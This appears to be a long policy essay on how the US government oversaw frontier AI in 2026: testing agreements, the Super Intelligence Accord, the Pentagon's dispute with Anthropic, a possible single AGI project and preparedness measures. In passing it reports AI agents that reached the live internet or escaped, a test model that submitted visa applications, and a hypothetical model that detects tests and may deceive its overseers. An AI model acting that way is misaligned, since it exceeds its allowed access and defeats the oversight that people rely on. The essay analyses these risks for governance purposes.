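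Each side also lacks information that the other has. Developers see new capabilities first, often during training, but officials may know more about what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing environments. To judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers need access to the model and must know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. After a sale to the military, the developer can't see how its model is used. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its model Claude to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*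 (2026).

### Testing and early access

The American arrangements of 2026 began on 5 May, when CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before release and for targeted research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*. CAISI has no legal power to stop a release, so a worrying result matters only if the company or another part of the government acts on it.

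President Trump's executive order of 2 June dealt mainly with hacking. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies are to develop classified benchmarks that companies may use to measure their models' cyber capabilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of covered models can then voluntarily give the government early access, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defences before attackers get the same tool. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and stated that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for AI models.

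Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats these two episodes as the real beginning of government control over releases.

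The early-access framework followed on August 4, when officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together its contents from sources and press reports. The framework covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, although one of her sources said neither condition was clearly defined. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment.

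The company's own staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model during the review. If so, the framework could slow research a little, because a developer couldn't make full use of its newest model to build the next one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days has the same purpose but would be compulsory and last two or three times as long.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

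1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
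4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The hacking clause responds to recent incidents at three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Independent auditors could catch the kind of mistaken assumption that let OpenAI's agent reach the live internet in September. But as Mascellino describes the Accord, the auditors report to the company's board rather than to the government, so the Accord does little to close the information gap. It also doesn't limit how fast companies go, and in Gan's model, better audits make a catastrophe less likely but encourage companies to go faster.

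The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, which the signatories interpret differently from some of the president's advisers. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

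### Is early access a form of licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June and August measures together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also told Nolan that the measures were a "de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach.

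The June order rules out a true licensing system, in which releasing a model without approval would be illegal. But a company that has just watched the government pull a rival's models from public access may not feel free to refuse a request. No company is publicly known to have refused and released its model anyway, so outsiders can't tell how voluntary the system is. OpenAI seems to have lost little, since the administration cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants that power to come with mandatory disclosure and court review.

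Secrecy is harder to defend than early access. On 9 September a group of organisations that included both Americans for Prosperity and Common Cause asked Trump to publish the framework. They accept in their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026) that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts. For example, a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass or fail them. But this doesn't explain why the definitions, the deadlines or the rules for choosing trusted partners have to be secret. If those rules are secret, an administration could give early access to its friends and deny it to their opponents without anyone outside knowing.

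The letter also warns that a rulebook known only to the largest companies will favour them. The framework could help or hurt those companies, because it appears to leave out open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models avoid the review, but customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. The framework would also miss the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A review that delayed an American model by the full 30 days would use up about a third of the three-month public lead that American companies have over the best of those Chinese models.

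The administration replies that it is working with the industry rather than imposing rules from above. In the White House fact sheet, it says that government and companies must act together on new cyber and national security problems, and that it is not picking winners and losers. The case for working together is reasonable, because the government can't warn hospitals and banks in time about a model's hacking abilities if it learns of them on release day. But it is hard to check whether the administration is favoring some companies while the framework is secret. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give oversight to a civilian agency. She argues that people could see and question the oversight there.

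### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest bargaining of 2026 was over military use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

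On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that a hostile company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use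 of Claude in an operation abroad. Yet on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about largely the same events. The table draws on the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

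| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because it can't reach or change a model once the Pentagon has it | Yes, because it shapes each new version in training, and its motives don't matter |
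| Did the government punish it for its views? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
| Could the Pentagon act before hearing the company? | No | Yes, because it needed to move quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

The disagreement over control is partly technical. A deployed model doesn't change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before use. But AI improves so quickly that the military will want new versions, and the majority in Washington wrote that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber". A developer could build a restriction into the next version even if it can't alter the current one. This makes the military dependent on the developer, although the same is true of every AI supplier. The government conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier than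 any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now, but the case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear it, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The San Francisco case has moved to the Ninth Circuit appeals court and was continuing there in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

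### Who can say no

Anthropic refused to supply Claude without limits, and nobody forced it to. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the refusal didn't deny the military a capable model. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal of its own. Michael said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company that sets a limit alone is in much the same position as one that slows down alone, because its rivals can take the business. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

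The agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. If the majority's ruling stands, companies can still refuse those terms, but they may need to be able to absorb large losses.

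The Pentagon's supporters say the military can't plan properly if a supplier's moral objections might restrict what it does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument for changing suppliers or using several, and Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. It is a weaker argument for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, as Hegseth first announced.

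The government also found it hard to do without the company. In April White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer with a capability nobody else has is hard to shut out completely, but this protection lasts only as long as its lead. A company that wants to resist government demands therefore has another reason to stay ahead.

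### Closer forms of control

Governments can go further than access agreements in several ways. The mildest is to attach conditions to what they buy. The Pentagon used procurement to remove restrictions on AI, but a government could also refuse to buy from developers that fail a safety audit. OpenAI's blueprint includes a "procurement gate", but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this gate, like the blueprint's audits and evaluations, has prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't spell out. Procurement conditions also put little pressure on a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, unless the government extends them to contractors and their suppliers.

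Under the Defense Production Act, the president has emergency powers to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, even if they don't want to sell, and to control the distribution of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might use these powers to claim most of the available computing power, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts. It might also fail in practice, because the government can't easily make unwilling researchers build a good model, even though it can order their company to deliver one.

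A government can also buy part of a company, as the US government did in 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A stake could give it information and, with enough votes, influence over major decisions. But it would give the government a financial reason to want the company to beat its competitors. In the European exercises on cyber misuse, officials were reluctant to act against a developer they had funded, and a government that owned shares might be even more reluctant.

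In a public–private project, companies would keep their staff and commercial business. The government would provide guarded sites, electricity and intelligence in return for a say in what the companies train. The August framework reportedly provides for reviewing unreleased models in secure facilities, which is a small step in this direction. It would be difficult to decide who makes the final decision when the partners disagree. The dispute over Claude shows how quickly such disagreements can escalate.

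### A single government project

The furthest step is to bring all frontier development into one project under government control. Aschenbrenner predicted something close to this. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it is likely or desirable, but asks how to make it less dangerous. She proposes seven safety features:

- **Reporting.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
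- **Pauses.** Anyone on the technical staff can halt a training run at once, but extending the halt requires approval from increasingly senior people.
- **A board.** Civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject the main decisions.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** A team separate from the people managing the risks estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
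- **A geopolitics division.** It follows rivals' progress and prepares for military threats, theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **Verification.** Researchers develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips.
- **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how much authority AI systems have over research, and oversight increases as they speed it up.

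The reporting rules are modeled on a US government channel for urgent intelligence. In the channel's first year, the time to get a warning to the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The pause rules are modeled on factories such as Toyota's, where any line worker can pull a cord to stop production. In the AGI project, a technician who stopped a run might have an hour to justify it in writing. If the concern remained, the board would decide whether to resume.

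Development would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training begins and before staff use the new model. The technical team would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them, so she expects pauses to be necessary. Pauses conflict with the usual reason for such a project, which is to reach AGI before China. She wants the project's leaders to be able to abandon that goal if the evidence turns against it, but the Manhattan Project continued after its original reason had disappeared, and these leaders would by then have staff, data centres and promises to defend.

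The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American companies. It could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor would take the lead. In both Gan's and Polborn's models, going from two developers to one makes catastrophe less likely. But foreign developers would remain, so the project might only replace several American competitors with one large one, still racing against several Chinese developers. The possible gain in security is clearer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help.

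A guarded national project would also alarm other governments, and Katzke and Futerman expect it to provoke sabotage or war. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the start for an outcome in which rivals keep their sovereignty, though she admits this may be impossible. Rivals would also have to believe the plan, which would be hard if the project were secret.

Premise 5 is that the winner stays in control of the system and of the people who run it. The safety features address both parts. They could help a great deal with control of the system, because a single project could test models more slowly and give technicians the power to stop work, which few companies do. Controlling the people who run it is harder, because a single project removes the other developers. When Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, it was an independent company with its own money, lawyers and public voice.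 Inside a government project, the same objection would come from an employee with a security clearance, or from a board whose authority depends on the president obeying the law that created it.

Leaving development to companies doesn't solve this problem either, since a chief executive with superintelligence would answer to even fewer people. But the events of 2026 suggest that outside checks on a government project might work poorly. Members of Congress had to ask for the rules on early access to frontier models. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government six months after Trump's ban, and by then the Pentagon had already replaced Claude in Maven, one of its main military systems. A court reviewing a secret AGI project would have less information and might well rule even later.

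## National security planning and preparedness measures

In 2026 the US government mostly dealt with dangerous AI systems after companies had built them. It put export controls on Mythos two months after Anthropic announced the model, and by October it was warning companies not to report incidents late. National security planning for transformative AI is meant to do more of this work in advance. Its goal is preparedness, the capacity to anticipate dangerous developments, decide quickly and respond, whenever they occur.

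### Why planning starts before anyone is sure

Weapons stay in service for decades, and AI could change the science behind them in much less time. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) uses submarines as an example. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate, and sensors in 2040 would be as good as planners had expected for 2130.

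The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. These submarines deter a nuclear attack only while an enemy can't find them. One that first sails shortly after 2040 and serves for about 40 years will retire in the early 2080s. Before it first sails, the science of detecting submarines will be about 50 years ahead of anything its designers expected it to face.

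A much smaller speed-up would still disrupt the plan. The sensors expected for 2080 would arrive in about 2047 at three times the old rate of progress, and in 2055 at twice the old rate, when the submarine would still have 25 years of service left.

The example assumes that faster science leads to working equipment. Someone would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean, and the same research might produce quieter submarines or better decoys. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military effect depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in governments expecting large effects from AI. But the Navy has to choose its designs long before anyone can settle these questions. It can leave room in the hull for later equipment, pay for research on decoys and avoid relying on submarines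 alone. These measures would be useful even if AI changed undersea sensing only a little.

Planning has to start early when preparation takes longer than the warning period. A country that needs five years to rebuild a defence and expects one year of clear warning will be exposed for four years if it waits for the warning. For this reason, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), rejects a wait-and-see approach to many AI risks. It adds that a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades.

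The standard for action in Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, is that a threat be plausible, not certain. That standard is too loose by itself, because nearly any danger is plausible to someone, and American planners who prepared for a plausible Soviet missile force built far more weapons than they needed. IFP offers a stricter filter in its report on pacing. A measure should:

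- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never comes
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse

The third test is most useful when forecasts differ. Being able to run without its computer network helps a hospital whether the attacker is an AI agent in 2028 or a criminal gang next month.

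Evidence alone may not get officials to act. One security expert interviewed by Pruet and colleagues said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." This supports letting officials use the systems themselves and running exercises like RAND's.

### Five problems that pull against each other

In testimony to the Senate, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, set out what RAND thinks a government should plan for:

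1. **Decisive weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences all at once.
2. **Shifts in power.** Countries that adopt AGI widely might overtake others, for instance because it changes whether armies can hide or whether large numbers beat precision.
3. **Wider access to weapons of mass destruction.** AGI might guide people without expertise through the steps of making them.
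4. **AI agents beyond control.** A system might escape and act in the world on its own.
5. **Instability.** The pursuit of AGI might itself bring on a conflict, whether or not anyone succeeds.

A measure against one of these problems can make another worse. For example, the Pentagon might fear a sudden cyberattack and let AI agents defend its networks without human approval, since the attack could be over in minutes. This would help protect against decisive weapons, but a malfunctioning agent would then have access to sensitive networks and permission to act on them, which makes loss of control more dangerous. If the agents were also allowed to disable the attacker's computers, a foreign government could reasonably see them as weapons.

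Mitre's own advice could similarly add to the instability he warns about. He wants the government to understand the technology, experiment with military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon, and prepare for contingencies such as a Chinese breakthrough. A government needs to know whether a wonder weapon is possible even if it only wants to defend against one, but a rival that discovers the search has a reason to begin its own.

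### Warning

Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which all the warning signs are inside one company. Its last model made AI research two to three times as fast, and its new model seems to make research ten times as fast. Tests suggest the new model can detect when it is being tested and may soon be able to deceive its overseers. The company still uses the model for research because it fears a less careful rival will do so first. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to call.

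Wasil and colleagues propose that officials regularly interview employees of frontier developers, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. If officials asked the same questions each time, such as how much of the research AI now does, they could spot a sudden change without waiting for a finished model. The proposals also include a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as there are at American nuclear plants. CAISI's testing agreements provide some of this oversight, but a test before release comes too late if the danger begins when a company uses the model internally.

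Interviews and inspections work only if the officials understand what they learn and keep it secret. Inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its view of what is safe. They would also have information that competitors and foreign spies want.

Whistleblowers can reveal dangers that a company doesn't disclose in interviews. A law can forbid employers from punishing people who report a danger, and can name an agency to receive the reports. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers in this way. CNAS asked Congress for stronger protection in November 2025, and IFP did the same in 2026. The agency would need technical staff to check the reports, because employees can be mistaken.

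The federal government is building an incident-reporting system, led by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who argued for the case against Anthropic. The system should give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael and his colleagues told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

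Threatening to punish companies for hiding AI incidents works only if the government is likely enough to discover them. Suppose reporting an incident harms a company by 10 points, through lawsuits and bad publicity, and being caught hiding it harms the company by 50. The company does better by reporting only if its chance of being caught is above 20 percent. Some incidents leave evidence outside the company, such as an AI agent filling in a government form, but an agent deceiving its testers may leave none. For incidents like the latter, the government could make reporting less harmful to the company, for example by keeping prompt reports confidential, or make discovery more likely through inspectors and whistleblowers.

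Someone then has to interpret the reports. CNAS wants CAISI to be the government's centre of technical expertise and to lead its work on AI risks across agencies. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. The administration has instead given the leading roles to intelligence and defence officials, who know more about attackers than CAISI does but have more reason to keep their findings secret.

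CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness, so it wants officials to draft a mandatory scheme in case they need one. This plan depends on officials noticing when voluntary sharing fails, which may be hard because a company that stops reporting a problem looks much like one that has none.

Governments depend on intelligence agencies for warning about foreign AI programmes. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed them to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and IFP also wants better analysis. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a dedicated group at the Pentagon to follow AI development in China and other rival states. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the group write a secret assessment at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI projects. Harrigan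 also wanted at least half the technical staff working on AGI preparedness to have graduate-level training in AI or equivalent experience.

Good intelligence could prevent another mistaken panic like the one over the missile gap, but Harrigan's group would also look for weaknesses in rival systems that the United States could exploit. A Chinese official who learned of the work couldn't tell whether it was meant to prevent a panic or to choose targets.

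### Protecting models and research secrets

Wasil and colleagues want strong protection against theft in place before a sufficiently capable model exists, because a company that withdraws a dangerous model from its own service still can't recall a stolen copy. This protection means allowing fewer people and machines to reach the model's weights, limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them, and watching for theft by insiders. Research secrets are harder to guard because employees remember them when they move between companies.

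Companies already protect their models, though probably not well enough to stop a determined state. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the head of the National Security Agency to work with "willing private-sector companies" on ways to protect frontier models from theft and imitation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. IFP wants agreed security guidelines and a government facility to test them in. Harrigan suggested borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets.

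Those rules suit a small number of laboratories with one customer. A frontier developer has thousands of employees and serves its models to millions of people, so the same rules could slow its research and business considerably. Even perfect security may keep a capability scarce for only a few months, because the best open-weight models are close behind. That can still be enough time to repair the software that a new hacking model could attack.

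Strong security can also alarm rivals, especially any that rely on sabotage as a deterrent, as in MAIM.

### Deciding in advance

With a contingency plan, officials settle as much as possible before a crisis, so that they don't spend the first day working out who is in charge. If a developer discovered that someone had copied a model that can break into power companies' networks, the plan would specify what counts as confirmation, who tells the president, and which power companies to warn first. It would also specify which law allows the government to order computers disconnected, who contacts Beijing, and what that person may reveal.

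Writing a crisis plan is useful even if the crisis never comes, because planners find out what is missing. They may discover, for instance, that no agency has the power to disconnect a private data centre. Harrigan's amendment would require the Pentagon to look for such gaps in its legal powers, staff and relationships, and to define several tiers of AGI by what a system can do, for example in cyberattacks, deception or weapons research. A plan based on such tiers could take effect without prior agreement that AGI had arrived.

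Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the government's National Preparedness Report did not include risks from AI. They asked for plans with clear triggers, a division of responsibility between agencies, and regular drills. A year later, CNAS asked for much the same, and also for a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. It is not publicly known whether the government now has contingency plans for a stolen model or an escaped agent.

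Plans can also do harm. An overly sensitive trigger would cause false alarms, and officials who have prepared for one scenario may treat a different crisis as if it were the same. Emergency powers are a more serious worry. A president who can seize computing power to stop a runaway system could use the same authority against a company that had merely refused a contract. The dispute with Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. A time limit, prompt notice to Congress and quick court review would reduce the danger, but lawmakers need to write these safeguards into law before an emergency.

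### Responding to incidents

People responding to an incident have to contain the damage, find out what happened and warn others who may be exposed. For an escaped AI agent, containment could mean cancelling its passwords, cutting its access to computing power and searching for copies. The developer has the records needed to trace the agent, but the victims control the computers it has entered. Internet and cloud companies may be the only ones able to block it quickly.

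CNAS therefore focuses on connections between these groups. It wants AI companies to help update the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's response guides and to have seats in the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body for exchanging warnings about threats. It also recommends joint exercises and a formal review after each incident. A review like those that follow air crashes would be particularly useful, because the public accounts of the escapes in 2026 come largely from the companies involved.

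Some preparedness measures already exist. Agencies and companies have long experience with ordinary cyberattacks, and the government should learn of AI incidents sooner through the new reporting system. But this experience may not apply well to attacks by AI agents. Responders usually assume that human attackers get tired, want money or fear arrest, and an AI agent may do none of these things.

CNAS also wants the United States to discuss incident response with its adversaries. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could be a start if each side knows which incidents it will report.

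### Resilience

Resilience limits the damage when warning and prevention fail. In cyber defence, it means repairing software quickly, keeping backups that an attacker can't reach, and dividing networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the committee overseeing security for the government's most sensitive systems 30 days to make those systems' cyber defence a priority. IFP wants several agencies to invest more in cyber defence generally. Many hospitals, water companies and local governments would need money and technicians as well as advice.

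In biosecurity, resilience means finding an outbreak early, for example by testing wastewater, and then producing tests, drugs and vaccines quickly. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would help before anyone had identified the pathogen. IFP wants Congress and the health agencies to pay for more of these measures. Countries already have some of them because of natural epidemics, but vaccines still take months to make and distribute.

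Resilience is useful against terrorists, hostile states, runaway AI and ordinary accidents, so officials don't need to agree on which is most likely. But IFP warns that some fields may favour the attacker, so that new AI capabilities produce threats faster than anyone can build defences. If so, resilience would have to be combined with limits on who gets those capabilities or how fast they improve.

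Frelinger and Mueller propose a national strategy centred on resilience, which they call AGI Rideout. They think the United States should make its AI industry hard to cripple, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep its options open whatever course the technology takes. It should neither stake everything on reaching AGI first nor try to slow AGI's arrival. If the United States is confident it can survive a rival's breakthrough, it has less reason to panic about one.

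This strategy works only if a country can survive coming second, so it fails if premise 1 is true in its strongest form. It also does little about the risk that a domestic company loses control of its own system, since it accepts whatever pace developers choose. A rival might also see some of the countermeasures as a threat. For example, a defence that could stop most of China's missiles would worry Chinese leaders even if the United States built it because of AI.

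### Keeping an agreement possible

Two governments that wanted to slow AI development together would need a way to verify each other's compliance. They can't invent one in the middle of a crisis, so IFP wants the United States to develop the verification tools now, without yet deciding whether to use them.

Inspectors could check a declared data centre by sampling its work at random. The data centre would save regular snapshots of its work and a record of the calculations between them. An inspector would pick random intervals between snapshots, and a sealed machine inside the building would repeat the calculations for those intervals. The machine would report only whether the results matched, so the inspector would not need to see the model. If an operator had hidden forbidden work in 1 percent of the intervals, checking 300 intervals at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at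 least one violation (1 − 0.99^300).

This check does not cover data centres the operator never declared. To find those, governments would have to track advanced chips and look for unexplained buildings and electricity use. IFP therefore recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. For cooperative checks, it proposes a consortium led by CAISI and industry, equipment for testing new methods, prizes, research programmes and one fully verifiable data centre. Most of this is still research or proposals.

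IFP also suggests that an agreement might regulate automated AI research. The government would first define which kinds are too dangerous. A company that crossed this threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research, to defences for society, or to new uses for existing AI. People who doubt that automated research will ever speed up progress much could accept such a rule, because they expect it never to apply. The threshold would be difficult to set, because companies would know more about it than officials and would have a reason to argue that they were just below it.

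Two of IFP's recommendations are also in tension. It wants the United States to develop verification with China, and to lengthen its lead over China through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP expects the longer lead to give Washington time and leverage, which may make Beijing distrust the offer of verification, much as it rejected Amodei's September essay. Developing some of the tools jointly from the start would make them easier to trust, but each side would also learn how to defeat them.

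### Which measures suit any forecast

Measures differ in how much they depend on AGI arriving soon and in how they look from abroad.

| Measure | State in December 2026 | Worth having if AI progress is slow? | Would it alarm a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, interviews and whistleblower protection | Federal reporting system under construction; some protection in California | Yes, because incidents are already happening | Hardly |
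| Intelligence on foreign AI programmes | Ordered in 2025; results secret | Yes | Somewhat, because it can also guide sabotage |
| Protection of models and secrets | Company measures; government protocols ordered in June | Yes, because theft also costs companies money | Yes, if models move to military sites |
| Contingency plans and drills | Exercises exist; any federal plans are not public | Yes, because they cost little | Hardly, unless they include attacks |
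| Cyber defence and biosecurity | Partial | Yes | Hardly |
| Weapons to counter rivals' military AI | Mostly secret | Only some of them | Yes |
| Verification tools | Research and proposals | Partly, because better chip tracking also helps to catch smugglers | Less if both sides develop them |
| A single government AGI project | Proposed, not begun | No | Very much |

Along with exercises and response plans, Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess the value of a centralised, highly secure project to build AGI. The assessment would not commit anyone to such a project, but because the amendment's text was published, any foreign government could see that Congress was being asked to consider the idea.

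Measures that are useful under any AI forecast also tend to be the least alarming, since they protect against harm from any source. States can therefore start on them before deciding whether to race. These measures may still be underfunded, because nobody can identify the attacks that repairing a network prevented.

### What governments have prepared

The main American planning body is the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027.

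It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). These match the parts of Mitre's list on attacks, weapons of mass destruction and escaped agents. None directly covers shifts in power between countries or a race that ends in war, although those are the problems that the government's next actions are most likely to affect.

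The force's members disagree on how much the government should do. According to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Michael is among the officials wary of slowing development or burdening new competitors, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight. Kupor argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He and other officials expect outside audits and reports to company boards to constrain companies, because executives who mislead investors can face securities lawsuits. This approach could discourage lying about known dangers, but it gives the government no plan for dangers that the auditors miss.

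*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders and the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the Accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The Accord is still not binding, so a company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps lose the administration's goodwill.

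Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects AI companies to form a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves by that definition. He wants a national laboratory or similar centre to help choose what they measure, and seats for public-interest groups, hospitals and banks that use the models. The organisation would also need clear legal limits, since competitors would be agreeing on common rules.

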